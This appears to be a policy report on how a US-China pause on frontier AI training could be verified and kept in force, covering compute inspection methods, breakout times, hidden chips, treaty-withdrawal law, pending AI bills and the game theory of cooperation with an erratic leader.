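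Power meters are useful because AI chips use so much electricity. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts. If the pause required chips to be switched off, a meter and a few inspectors would help a lot in checking compliance. But MIRI's draft would let companies keep running their existing models for customers. A busy data centre draws a lot of power whether it is serving customers or training a forbidden model, so inspectors would need to know what the chips were being used for.

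One way to check what the chips are doing is to sample their work. Operators would declare what each group of chips did and when. A device on the network cables would record the traffic and compute a "hash" of it, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the data. The inspectors would hold the hashes while the operators kept the data. Later, the inspectors would pick some records at random, and computers that both sides trusted would rerun the declared work to check that the results matched the records.

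Inspectors can catch a large violation by checking a small sample of records. Suppose, with invented numbers, that hiding a training run means falsifying 300 of 100,000 records. If inspectors check 1,000 at random, they have about a 95 percent chance of picking at least one false record, though they still have to recognise it as false.

Most of this equipment exists only as designs or laboratory tests. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) gives a schematic design for a device that would hash and timestamp all traffic entering and leaving a data centre. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026) proposes a sampling system that engineers could fit quickly to existing sites. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) tests whether the current a chip draws can reveal what it is doing. According to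 *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford report, governments should be able to verify rules on AI work in data centres within a few years if they make a serious effort. The field is still small. About 40 people attended what Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* describes as the first workshop of its kind on verifying AI treaties.

In the meantime, governments could use a cruder measure, in which inspectors have operators connect their chips with slow cables. The chips could still run existing models but could not train large new ones, because training a model, at least with the methods of 2025, requires chips to exchange far more data with one another than running one does.

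Controls built into chips could eventually replace some of the inspectors. A chip might keep a tamper-proof log of its work, or stop unless both governments renewed its licence. MIRI relies on a 2024 estimate that controls able to withstand a hostile state would take two to five years to develop, while weaker ones could be available in months. Companies would then have to replace or refit existing chips, and MIRI hopes refitting would take one to two years. Baker and colleagues warn that governments would also have to trust chipmakers, which could build in secret weaknesses.

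Human sources need no new technology. Baker and colleagues include whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence among their six layers of verification, and think these would be the quickest to set up. Nobody knows how well they would work, because that depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. MIRI's draft would protect whistleblowers and offer them asylum, which would matter a lot to an engineer in a secret Chinese or American project.

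Satellites can check some of what is reported about data centres. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compared images of two data centres, in Memphis and the United Arab Emirates, with the construction milestones their owners had announced. Satellites also helped verify compliance with the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, but their images can't show what a chip is calculating.

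### How long would a breakout take?

Suppose a leader abandons a pause and orders a training run of 10^27 operations, and each chip delivers 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. That is about 40 percent of an H100's theoretical maximum, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. One million chips would finish the run in about 29 days, and 100,000 chips would take about 290 days.

Now suppose the agreement requires six months' notice of withdrawal. A leader who respected that would give the partner six months to prepare with either number of chips. But a leader could announce the exit and start training the same day. With one million chips, that leader would have the finished model five months before the notice period ended. With 100,000, the run would be only 63 percent complete when the period ended, and the partner would have had six months to restart its own training. The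 notice therefore protects the partner against such a leader only if the leader has the smaller number of chips.

These figures would be lower with newer chips. Nvidia's B200 performs a little over twice as many operations per second as the H100, or about 9 × 10^14 useful operations per second at the same efficiency.

| Chips available | Time for 10^27 operations on H100s | Time on B200s |
|---|---|---|
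| 1,000,000 | 29 days | 13 days |
| 100,000 | 290 days | 130 days |
| 10,000 | 8 years | 3.5 years |

With B200s, six months' notice would not protect the partner even from a leader with 100,000 chips. But frontier training runs have also grown. The research group Epoch AI estimated that xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 operations to train. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) reports that the compute used to train frontier models had roughly doubled every six months for a decade. If that growth continued, the largest runs at the end of 2026 would take between 3 × 10^27 and 4 × 10^27 operations. A million B200s could complete a run of 4 × 10^27 operations in about 51 days.

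A country leaving a pause would still have its best existing model and could improve it with much less compute than a new one would need. For this reason, MIRI's draft sets a separate limit of 10^23 operations on further training of existing models. But developers also need time for experiments, failed runs and testing, which the table leaves out. A state with a million modern chips would probably need between a few weeks and a few months.

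A low cap is even quicker to break. By MIRI's figures, 100,000 H100s could exceed the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 operations in under three hours. No alarm would prevent that, but a model trained with that much compute would be much less dangerous than one trained with a thousand times more.

An impulsive leader also makes inspection more expensive. A modest chance of getting caught can deter a leader who weighs costs and benefits. In Gan's baseline example, inspections need only a 32 percent chance of catching a secret advance in time, because the agreement is already worth a lot to both sides. If an impulsive leader tried anyway, the advance would succeed 68 percent of the time. By Gan's formula, cutting that to 5 percent would take nearly eight times as much monitoring, which is more than four times the maximum the two countries would pay for. Gan's costs and payoffs are illustrative,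 so these ratios are only a rough guide. A cheaper way to get the same protection is to allow more time to respond, since doubling that time halves the monitoring needed under the formula.

### Moving the chips

Removing chips from a country lengthens its breakout time whatever its leader decides. If a country with one million H100s had already sent 900,000 of them abroad, its breakout time would be 290 days instead of 29. Lengthening the notice period from six months to twelve would not delay a leader who ignores it.

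Gathering the chips into a few declared sites gives better warning and makes the chips easier for other countries to disable, but it adds little delay. The chips run just as fast as before, and a leader could send soldiers to take control of all the sites in a day. Joint custody adds the time it takes to defeat the locks. If both governments had to approve each restart, for example, a leader acting alone would first have to break or replace the control system. Removing or destroying chips adds the time it takes to obtain new ones, which could be years for a country that can't make its own.

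The more a country can do with its chips during a pause, the sooner it can usually break out. MIRI estimates that a breakout might take a decade or more if governments dismantled the existing chips and the factories that make them. It chose to keep the chips because people benefit from existing AI models and it expects that inspectors can track how the chips are used. Connecting the chips with slow cables is a compromise. They can still serve customers, but someone would have to rewire the building before starting a large training run, and inspectors would probably notice the rewiring.

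MIRI's draft would require a country that wanted to leave to give 12 months' notice. During that year, the country would have to hand over all its large clusters and chip-making equipment, or make them permanently inoperable, under supervision. This is much stronger than notice alone, but it depends on the cooperation of a leader who has just decided to leave, and an erratic leader could refuse to give up the chips.

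MIRI acknowledges that barriers to withdrawal are hard to make work, and suggests some that could be set up before anyone wants to leave. The United States and China could each install switches in the other's clusters that would let them permanently shut down the chips there. They could require every new chip to have a licence that several governments must keep renewing, or put important data centres in third countries that could confiscate the equipment. If rivals accepted them, each of these measures would limit a leader who changed his mind overnight, though a switch that can disable a country's chips is also a tempting target for hackers.

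The number of chips also has to stay low. If a country that began with 100,000 H100s doubled its stock every six months, its breakout time would fall from 290 days to 145 after six months and 72 after a year. Gan finds the same problem in a fuller model, where compute doubles every six months during the pause. The lagging country would need 12 months to catch up at the start but only 5.7 months two years later. In the baseline example, the two countries can sustain the pause for about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to about 32 months, still far short of the five years in Plan A. For this reason, MIRI's draft would let the United States and China jointly limit chip production. A pause of several years would probably need such a limit from the start.

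### Better algorithms and hidden chips

Counting chips becomes less useful as developers learn to do more with each one. MIRI cites an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls threefold every year. At that rate, if training a model on 100,000 H100s takes 290 days now, training an equally capable one on the same chips would take about 97 days next year and 32 the year after. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the compute needed about sevenfold.

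MIRI proposes banning research that would bring such savings and letting the treaty's technical staff lower the limits immediately when they see a danger. Their changes would lapse after thirty days unless the United States and China approved them. Interviews and whistleblowers would help enforce the research ban. MIRI thinks enforcement is possible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

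Controlling research is the weakest part of the scheme, because people can develop new ideas without a building or a power line for inspectors to find. MIRI judged in August 2025 that existing AI models couldn't do much to advance this research, but AI agents now do a growing share of the leading laboratories' research, so inspectors would also have to check what the permitted models were working on. A pause should still slow progress somewhat, since researchers test many of their ideas by training models. But because some progress would continue, the agreement would have to lower its compute limits regularly, and an erratic leader could use each revision to try to renegotiate the whole agreement.

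Hidden data centres are the other gap in the count. Koopmanschap and Barten report that researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They think much of the rest is traceable, which would leave around a million unaccounted for. Satellites can reliably find a site with 10,000 H100s, because it needs far more cooling equipment than other buildings of its size. A site with 1,000 uses the same kind of chillers as hospitals and supermarkets, and 100 H100s fit inside a shipping container. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out a site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s that a state is deliberately hiding, though they think the upper end would be difficult to conceal.

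The danger from a hidden site depends on its breakout time. A secret stock of 10,000 H100s would need eight years for the 10^27 run, so it is not an immediate threat. But if algorithms improve threefold each year, after two years the same chips could train an equally capable model in less than a year. A site with 100,000 chips would be dangerous from the beginning, though the state would have to keep its staff and suppliers quiet for most of a year. The partner can tolerate some hidden chips if it is fairly sure they are too few to finish a dangerous run before someone discovers them. The number it can tolerate shrinks every year as algorithms improve.

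A government could also rent chips in other countries, so any count has to record who uses each chip as well as where it is. MIRI's draft would put inspectors in the data centres of every country that joined and generally forbid the sale of AI chips to countries that didn't. Export controls could serve as a trial, since *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* argues that checks on where exported chips go and who uses them could later support an international agreement. Such checks only detect violations, so governments would still have to decide how to respond.

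### Inspections and secrets

Data centres hold valuable secrets, including AI model weights, customer data and sometimes military work, so governments may refuse the inspections that would make a pause believable. Gan's model includes the financial cost of monitoring but not the harm that transparency could do to a country's security, so it probably makes agreement look easier than it is.

Inspectors can learn a lot without seeing secrets. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes a sampling design in which the record of what ran on the chips stays confidential because it contains business secrets and customer data. Under MIRI's draft, inspectors could not take storage devices or data out of a training site, and the most sensitive sites could have more automated checks and fewer foreign visitors. The 1987 INF Treaty offers a precedent. Inspectors could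 weigh trucks leaving former missile factories, and in some cases X-ray them, but could not enter the factories. If chips are off, inspectors need to confirm little more than that they are still off.

These measures protect the models better than they protect the buildings. A partner that left the agreement would keep its copy of the chip register and could use it to choose targets. Satellites have probably found most of the largest sites already, so the register would mainly reveal smaller ones. A government that thinks its partner's leader might turn hostile still has reason to delay listing the smaller sites until the agreement has lasted for a while.

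### If a leader expels the inspectors

A leader can order inspectors out within hours. Baker and colleagues reply that other governments could presume that a state refusing to cooperate was breaking the rules, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation. Expelling inspectors would then warn those governments of a possible violation, and they would keep monitoring the state through satellites and intelligence agencies.

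Verification could warn other governments that a country had quit the pause. The usefulness of that warning would depend on breakout time, which is how long the country would then need to build the AI that the pause was meant to prevent. North Korea expelled nuclear inspectors in December 2002 and tested its first nuclear weapon in October 2006, so other governments had nearly four years to respond, although they failed to stop it. If a country with a million AI chips quit a compute pause, they would have only weeks to respond.

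An erratic leader might also expel inspectors for reasons unrelated to AI, such as a quarrel over tariffs, and let them back a month later. The partner would have to decide whether to restart its own training, and restarting could destroy an agreement that the leader had never meant to leave. MIRI's draft would require chips to stay off whenever inspectors couldn't confirm how a country was using them. If the chips had expiring licences, they would stop by themselves once the inspectors stopped renewing them. The partner could then wait to see whether the leader calmed down. Without expiring licences, the leader who had just expelled the inspectors would have to order the chips switched off, and would be unlikely to do so.

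### Promises that cost less to lose

How much a government stands to lose if its rival suddenly leaves an agreement depends on how far it falls behind by complying and how long it takes to recover. Suppose, with invented numbers, that both have paused training, and the government takes one month to discover that its rival has resumed and another three months to restart its own training. The rival would train alone for four months. Leaving an agreement that only required them to report accidents would give the rival no such lead, because both would have been training all along.

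| Commitment | What the partner has given up if the other side leaves | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Incident alerts | Details of past accidents | Nothing to restart |
| Shared tests | Testing methods it can't take back | Keeps its own tests |
| Notice of large training runs | Information about its own plans | Stops giving notice |
| Cap on training runs | The larger models it would have built | Months, or longer if it has too few chips |
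| Verified pause | All the development it stopped | May never catch up if the other side breaks out first |

Even the safer commitments, such as sharing tests for dangerous AI abilities, carry some risk. A government that has seen its rival's tests knows which abilities the rival looks for and could train a model to hide them. The rival can limit the damage by sharing older tests and keeping some back, but the more it keeps back, the less useful the exchange is.

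MIRI suggests a sequence that begins with joint declarations and some information sharing. The United States and China would then set up secure channels, give each other advance notice of large training runs, and exchange confidential annual reports on their most important systems. Limits on training would come only after that, together with tests of the inspection methods. If one country's leader is erratic, this order lets the partner try out registers and network devices while it is still free to train. If the leader withdrew at that stage, the partner would lose some information but keep the equipment and the experience.

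Incident alerts also leave a partner exposed if it relies on them too much. A government that cut back its own intelligence on foreign AI projects because it expected alerts would be slow to learn of an accident if the other side had stopped sending them.

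## Can law stop one leader from ending an agreement?

Inspectors can report that a leader has quit an agreement, but only someone with legal power over him can stop him. In the United States, who has that power depends on the legal form of the president's promise.

### Five forms of an American promise

A political commitment is a statement that creates no legal duty. The Iran nuclear deal was a political commitment, and all the promises the United States and China have made to each other on AI appear to be too. In American law, a treaty is an agreement that two-thirds of the senators voting have approved. An executive agreement also binds the country under international law but doesn't need that vote. Presidents make some executive agreements on their own authority and submit others to both houses of Congress, which approved the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) this way in 1993.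 Congress can also require the promised conduct by ordinary statute, which binds American companies and officials whatever happens abroad.

| Form | Who has to approve it | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|
| Political commitment | The president | The president |
| Executive agreement on the president's authority | The president | The president |
| Agreement approved by both houses | Majorities in both houses | The president, according to the Justice Department |
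| Treaty | Two-thirds of senators voting | The president, in practice |
| Statute | Both houses and the president, or two-thirds of each house over a veto | Both houses and the president, or two-thirds of each house over a veto |

The first four forms differ much more in how hard they are to make than in how easily a president can leave them. In 2018, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose opinions guide the rest of the executive branch, considered whether the president could withdraw from NAFTA without new legislation. It concluded that he could, because Congress had set no limits on his authority to do so, as Lawfare's *OLC Releases Opinions on the President’s Obligations Related to NAFTA* reports.

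### Do treaties last longer?

Treaties seem to last longer than executive agreements, even though a president can withdraw from a treaty without anyone else's approval. In *Giving the Treaty a Purpose* (2019), the legal scholar Julian Nyarko compared 7,966 agreements that the United States concluded between 1982 and 2012. He used survival analysis, a method medical researchers use to track how many patients are still alive each year. He counted an agreement as ended when it disappeared from *Treaties in Force*, the State Department's annual list. As a hypothetical example, if 2 percent of treaties and 4 percent of executive agreements dropped off the list each year, 67 percent of the treaties would remain after twenty years, but only 44 percent of the executive agreements.

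Nyarko found that treaties lasted longer than executive agreements, even after he allowed for other differences between them. He attributes this to the political effort needed to win the Senate's consent, and concludes that a president who chooses a treaty signals a stronger commitment.

However, presidents don't choose between treaties and executive agreements at random. If they send the Senate only those agreements that both parties already expect to keep, treaties will outlast executive agreements even if the Senate vote does nothing to make them last. Statistical controls can adjust for an agreement's subject, but not for what the president privately expected. The choice can still tell a partner country something about the current president's intentions, though not the next president's, because a president who planned to leave the agreement soon would be unlikely to spend months looking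 for 67 votes.

Koremenos (2019) objects that an agreement's duration is a poor measure of how serious the commitment was. A two-year research agreement that is honored until it expires drops off the list just as an abandoned one does. A treaty can also stay on the list for decades while a government ignores it. Most of the 7,966 agreements were also routine, so the average is weak evidence about a limit on a vital industry. The contrast between the ABM Treaty and the unratified SALT II is more relevant to an AI agreement, but it is only one pair of cases.

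### Leaving without permission

The US Constitution sets out how the country makes treaties but not how it leaves them. The Supreme Court could have settled the question in 1979, after Jimmy Carter gave notice that he was ending the defence treaty with Taiwan. Senator Barry Goldwater and other members of Congress sued, arguing that Carter needed Congress's approval. The Court threw out *Goldwater v. Carter* without deciding who was right. Four justices thought the dispute was political and not for courts to decide. Lewis Powell thought courts might be able to decide it, but only if Congress had actually opposed the president, which it had not.

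Congress opposed President Trump over the Open Skies Treaty, but only on timing. A 2019 statute required him to notify Congress 120 days before giving the other members notice of withdrawal. His government instead gave them notice on 22 May 2020, a day after announcing the decision, according to *United States Gives Notice of Withdrawal from Treaty on Open Skies* (2020). The Democratic chairmen of two House committees called this a "direct violation" of the statute in a letter summarised by the American Society of International Law. Arms Control Wonk (2020) pointed out that earlier exits had not involved such a direct clash between a president and a law.

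If Trump had waited the 120 days, the treaty's six-month notice period would have ended in March 2021, two months after Joe Biden took office. Biden had criticised the decision and could have cancelled the notice. He might not have, since he later declined to rejoin, citing Russian violations. Instead, the exit took effect on 22 November 2020, and no court ruled on it.

The government's defence, set out in the Office of Legal Counsel's *Congressionally Mandated Notice Period for Withdrawing from the Open Skies Treaty* (2020), was that the waiting period interfered with the president's "exclusive authority to execute treaties and to conduct diplomacy". That argument would apply to other treaties too. If it is right, Congress can't forbid a president from leaving a treaty either.

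In December 2023, Congress passed a statute that bars the president from leaving NATO without the consent of two-thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress. One of its sponsors was Marco Rubio, who became Trump's secretary of state in 2025. Executive Functions' *Can Trump Defy Congress and Pull Out of the North Atlantic Treaty?* notes that the statute would be unconstitutional under the Office of Legal Counsel's principle. Supporters of leaving have used the same argument. In April 2026, amid anger that European allies had not helped in the conflict with Iran, Power Line's *Can President Trump Withdraw From NATO* cited the office's Open Skies opinion as grounds for ignoring the statute.

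The statute's defenders have a reasonable case. The Congressional Research Service's *Separation of Powers and NATO Withdrawal* says the claim of exclusive power seems to go beyond the executive branch's long-standing position. *Congressional and Supreme Court Restraints on Treaty Termination* (2023) quotes the law professors Curtis Bradley and Jack Goldsmith, who accept that presidents may leave treaties when Congress is silent but think their authority is "much less certain" when Congress has barred it. They also think such a ban makes a court more likely to decide the case, because it would create the kind of conflict that Powell found missing in 1979.

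A court would still need someone entitled to sue. Since 1997 the Supreme Court has made it hard for individual members of Congress to do so, and an AI company that a president had freed from a compute cap would have no reason to sue. The judges would also have to act before the exit did its damage. Even if the suit succeeded and the United States legally remained a member, the president could still refuse to let the inspectors in. Beijing should therefore treat a ban on withdrawal as a political obstacle that might make a hesitant president stay, but that offers little protection in the critical months against a president willing to test the ban.

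### Exit clauses and escape clauses

Drafters can also plan for a government that changes its mind. The legal scholar Laurence Helfer counted 1,546 withdrawals from 5,416 multilateral agreements between 1945 and 2004. In his 2005 article, he compared an exit clause to insurance. A government that knows it can leave will accept stricter limits, or will sign an agreement it would otherwise have refused. But if leaving is too easy, governments will leave whenever compliance becomes inconvenient, so drafters require them to give notice and explain why they are leaving.

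North Korea showed how little a treaty's withdrawal conditions restrain a determined government. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice and an explanation. North Korea gave notice in March 1993 and suspended it in June, one day before it took effect. In January 2003 it announced that it was leaving and that it had to give only the one remaining day's notice.

A fixed term lets an unhappy leader wait for an agreement to expire instead of leaving it. Koremenos argued in 2001 that governments should prefer limited terms when they don't yet know who will gain most from an agreement, because they can renegotiate once they have learned. Her main case was the Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose members first agreed to 25 years and made it permanent in 1995. Governments face plenty of the same uncertainty about AI agreements. By contrast, *An International Agreement to Prevent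 the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes one that would last until developers can build superintelligence safely, and nobody knows when that will be. The drawback of fixed terms is that each renewal gives an erratic leader another chance to demand something unrelated. An agreement is also safer if it continues until both governments decide to end it, instead of lapsing unless both renew it.

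An escape clause lets a government suspend some of its duties for a while without leaving the agreement. Peter Rosendorff and Helen Milner explained in 2001 that trade agreements contain these clauses so that a government under sudden pressure at home can protect an industry temporarily, accept a penalty, and return to the rules. In March 2002 George W. Bush used such a clause to put tariffs of up to 30 percent on steel. The World Trade Organization ruled that he had not met the clause's conditions, and the European Union prepared to retaliate. Bush lifted the tariffs in December 2003, and the United States remained a member of the organization throughout.

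Rosendorff and Milner stress that using the clause must carry a penalty. The volatile leader in the earlier model quits in about 16 percent of quarters. Suppose his temptation to break the cap averages 0 with a standard deviation of 2, and the penalty for quitting is 2. Suppose he can also suspend part of the cap for one quarter, which carries a penalty of 1.2 and gives him 80 percent of what he would gain by quitting. He then suspends when his temptation is between 1.5 and 4, which happens in about 20 percent of quarters, and quits only when it is above 4, which happens in 2.3 percent. His chance of quitting at some point in a four-year term falls from 94 to 31 percent.

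If suspension carried no penalty, the leader would use it in half of all quarters, and the cap would have little effect. If the penalty were 2, he would never use it, because quitting would carry the same penalty and gain him more.

An AI agreement would need a much narrower escape clause than a trade agreement. A country with a million modern chips might finish a dangerous training run within weeks, so a general suspension for three months could be as bad as an exit. The clause might instead permit one declared run slightly above the cap, with inspectors present, in exchange for allowing the other side a run of the same size. That would give a leader who felt a sudden need for better cyber defences an alternative to leaving. It would not help with a leader too impulsive to follow the procedure.

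### Officials the president can dismiss

Someone has to keep the inspections and reports going when a president loses interest. For most of the past century, Congress could give such work to an agency whose members the president could dismiss only for misconduct or neglect. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ended that protection by six votes to three, in a case about Trump's firing of Rebecca Slaughter from the Federal Trade Commission. NPR's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reports that she was told only that her service was inconsistent with the administration's priorities. The ruling is likely to affect about two dozen agencies (Schonfeld, 2026, *Supreme Court strengthens Trump's firing power at independent agencies*).

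The Court made an exception for the governors of the Federal Reserve, the central bank (World Socialist Web Site, *Supreme Court backs Trump purge of regulatory agencies*, 2026). Congress could try to model an AI regulator on the Fed. But in 2025 the justices called the Fed a "uniquely structured, quasi-private entity", and it would be hard to design a new AI agency that fits that description.

This leaves people whom the president didn't appoint. State attorneys general answer to their own voters or state governments. Federal judges serve for life. Private auditors can keep reporting, as long as their licences don't depend on an official who fears for his job. International inspectors are harder to remove than an American commissioner, but a determined government can still remove them. In 2002 the United States led a successful campaign to dismiss José Bustani, the head of the chemical weapons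 inspectorate, midway through his term. A tribunal later ruled the dismissal unlawful and awarded him damages, but too late to save his job.

### Bills before Congress

A statute on AI safety would be harder for a president to undo than any agreement, because he can't repeal it alone. Congress had several proposals in late 2026 but had passed none of the major ones. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will have to start again.

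The most detailed bill is the FRONTIER Act, which was introduced on 23 July with sponsors from both parties, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Their developers would have to report serious incidents within 72 hours, and the larger companies would also have to publish safety plans and pay for outside audits. The commerce secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent risk of catastrophe. The bill defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

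None of these duties depends on an international deal, so they would survive a president's exit from one. State attorneys general could also sue over missing reports and audits. But the text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) leaves a hostile president several openings:

- The commerce secretary, whom the president can dismiss, would appoint the main regulator.
- If the US attorney general sued a company first, the states could not sue it over the same violations while that case continued. A friendly federal lawsuit might therefore shield the company.
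- Only the federal government could enforce an emergency order, and each final order would lapse after 90 days without a new finding of danger.
- The regulator could raise the 10^26 threshold but not lower it, even if better algorithms made smaller training runs dangerous.

The bill could also hinder a pause. Federal officials, "including the President", could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only through the bill's emergency procedure. That protects companies from an impulsive order, but a president who had agreed to a pause with Xi because of such a risk might have to impose it developer by developer, 90 days at a time. Congress could avoid this by passing a law for the pause that expressly referred to the procedure.

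A draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress leaked in October. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026) reports that it uses a similar threshold for catastrophe but requires the Commerce Department to persuade a federal court before blocking a model. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, explains that the court would not have to defer to the department, that auditors would not need a licence, and that states could not suspend a model themselves. He attributes this design to Anthropic's experience of being targeted by "a capricious executive branch". Court review is a sensible defence against a president who wants to punish a company, but it can't make a president act against a company he wants to leave alone, because only his own Commerce Department can bring the case. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic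 to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that Anthropic promised changes after safety advocates objected.

The SAFE AI Act, as outlined by Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, would let states keep stricter AI rules than the federal ones. Jacobs calls the federal rules "a floor – not a ceiling" in Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). If Washington stopped enforcing its own rules, California and New York could still enforce theirs. The FRONTIER Act would instead displace those states' laws on frontier AI, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

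Only the bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would keep something like a pause in force. It would ban superintelligence and halt advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. The department would also have to seek international agreements, but the ban would take effect without them. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) quotes Casar acknowledging that some people, including in the tech industry, oppose a mandatory pause without such an agreement. Their objection has force, because Beijing would have less reason to offer anything in return if American law required a halt whatever China did. The bill is also the least likely of the four to pass.

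Even a statute depends on the president to enforce it. In 2024 Congress voted by large majorities to ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it, and the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law in January 2025. Three days later Trump ordered the Justice Department not to enforce it, and he kept extending the delay for about a year until a sale went through. Most companies relied on his assurance that they would not face penalties. The law gave the states no power to enforce it, which is why it matters whether an AI statute does.

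Congress could address this more directly with a law that kept the cap on American companies in force for another 60 days after a president left an AI agreement, while Congress voted on whether to lift it. That would prevent a company from starting a training run the same day a president left in anger. The law would need an exception for proven Chinese cheating, and someone other than the president would have to judge the proof, perhaps a panel of judges with access to secret evidence. The delay would also have to be short, because if China really was cheating, it might finish first.

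### China and the European Union

Chinese law would do little to stop Xi Jinping from leaving a treaty, although on paper he has less power to do so than Trump does. China's constitution gives decisions on ratifying and ending treaties to a standing committee of the national legislature. But the Communist Party controls the legislature, which approved the end of presidential term limits in 2018 by 2,958 votes to 2. No Chinese court would overrule the party's leadership on a treaty. American negotiators would therefore gain little by insisting that China formally ratify an agreement.

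Other governments might gain more from rules that Chinese officials have to apply every day than from an agreement that Xi could end. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) describes how China is extending its general emergency system, which covers prevention, warning, response and recovery, to advanced AI. The paper suggests that tests before release and safety measures planned in advance, which Western laboratories already use, could fill gaps in the prevention and warning phases. Such rules would not lapse if Xi left an agreement with Washington, but he could still order officials to ignore them, and outsiders might not find out.

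Legal pressure from abroad has had mixed results with China. In January 2015 it scrapped its export quotas on rare earths after losing a case at the World Trade Organization. The winning side could have retaliated if China had kept the quotas. In 2016 China rejected an arbitration ruling against its claims in the South China Sea and faced no comparable penalty.

No single leader can end an agreement made by the European Union. The European Commission normally has to propose withdrawal, and the member governments have to approve it, usually with at least 15 of the 27 in favor, representing at least 65 percent of the EU's population. Many decisions also need the European Parliament's consent. The Commission proposed leaving the Energy Charter Treaty, which protects investments in fossil fuels, in July 2023, and the exit took effect nearly two years later, in June 2025.

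European policy can still change, even with so many governments involved. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes how the EU scrambled to revise its draft AI Act after ChatGPT appeared, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying some of the finished law's obligations. But other governments can see these changes coming and argue against them. The EU has a different weakness where decisions must be unanimous. Its economic sanctions on Russia had to be renewed every six months, and Hungary under Viktor Orbán repeatedly threatened to block them. One leader can't take the EU out of an agreement that continues by default, but may be able to block the renewal of one that would otherwise expire.

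### The price of a vote

Senate approval would make an American promise more durable, but the need for it may prevent the promise from being made. In 2012 a UN convention on the rights of disabled people won 61 votes in the Senate and needed 66. The Senate has had the Law of the Sea Convention since 1994 and has not voted on it. The legal scholar Edward Swaine mentions both cases in *Samsons or Methuselahs*, his reply to Nyarko, as reasons people ask what purpose treaties still serve.

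Delay can make an agreement outdated even when the vote succeeds. In 2010, the Senate approved the New START treaty more than eight months after it was signed. If the compute used in the largest AI training runs kept doubling every six months, it would reach about 2.7 times its starting level in that time, and the cap the negotiators had set might be out of date before it took effect.

Invented numbers can illustrate the choice between an executive agreement and one approved by the Senate. In an earlier example, a ten-year executive agreement had a 22 percent chance of surviving three elections, because each election had a 40 percent chance of producing a president who would abandon it. If Senate approval and a supporting statute cut that 40 percent to 15, the agreement's chance of surviving would rise to 61 percent. Insisting on a Senate vote would then be worthwhile only if the chance of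 winning it were above about 35 percent, ignoring any harm from delay.

Governments can sometimes use different legal forms for different parts of a deal. On the day they signed the ABM Treaty, Nixon and Brezhnev also signed a five-year interim agreement on offensive missiles. Both houses of Congress approved the interim agreement within four months, and the two governments kept observing its limits after it expired in 1977. An AI agreement could similarly begin with incident alerts and a register of chips, which the president would set up on their own authority while Congress considered a statute for the cap. If Congress refused, the Chinese government would learn how weak American support was before it had switched off any chips.

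## Which arrangements hold without trust in the leader?

When neither courts nor inspectors can hold a leader to an agreement, the remaining option is a self-enforcing agreement, which each party keeps out of self-interest. This does not require trust in the leader's character, but each side has to expect the rewards of cooperation to continue, and an erratic leader weakens that expectation.

### How an erratic leader can make a steady partner cheat

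In the first section's example, two states can each race or hold back. Suppose a state that races alone now scores 5 instead of 4. The score for cheating is T (5), for cooperation R (3) and for the collapse of cooperation P (1). As before, *d* is the weight on each year relative to the year before. Let *q* be the chance that the partner's leader, having complied this year, will still be in the agreement next year. If either side leaves, both race from then on.

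A steady government can compare how much each choice gains it over a race. Cheating gains it T − P, but only once. Cooperating gains it R − P this year and again in every later year that the agreement survives. Each year's gain counts for *dq* times the one before, so the gains add up to (R − P)/(1 − *dq*). Cooperating is at least as good as cheating when:

*dq* ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

With these scores the threshold is 0.5. In the earlier model of breach, the steady leader had about a 90 percent chance of keeping a promise for a year and the volatile leader about 50 percent. If *d* is 0.9, *dq* is 0.81 with the steady leader, so the partner cooperates, and 0.45 with the volatile leader, so the partner cheats. The partner cheats because the agreement is too likely to end for it to wait for the rewards, even though it wants the same things in both cases and the volatile leader hasn't broken a promise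 yet.

Splitting the deal into smaller steps can restore cooperation. If cheating on one step scores only 3.5, the threshold falls to 0.2, which even the volatile leader's partner meets. However, the steps have to reduce the score for cheating by a larger proportion than the other two scores. Halving all three would leave the threshold at 0.5.

Checking and responding faster also helps. If the two sides could do both every quarter instead of every year, *dq* would be about 0.82 even with the volatile leader, and the original deal would hold without changing what it covered.

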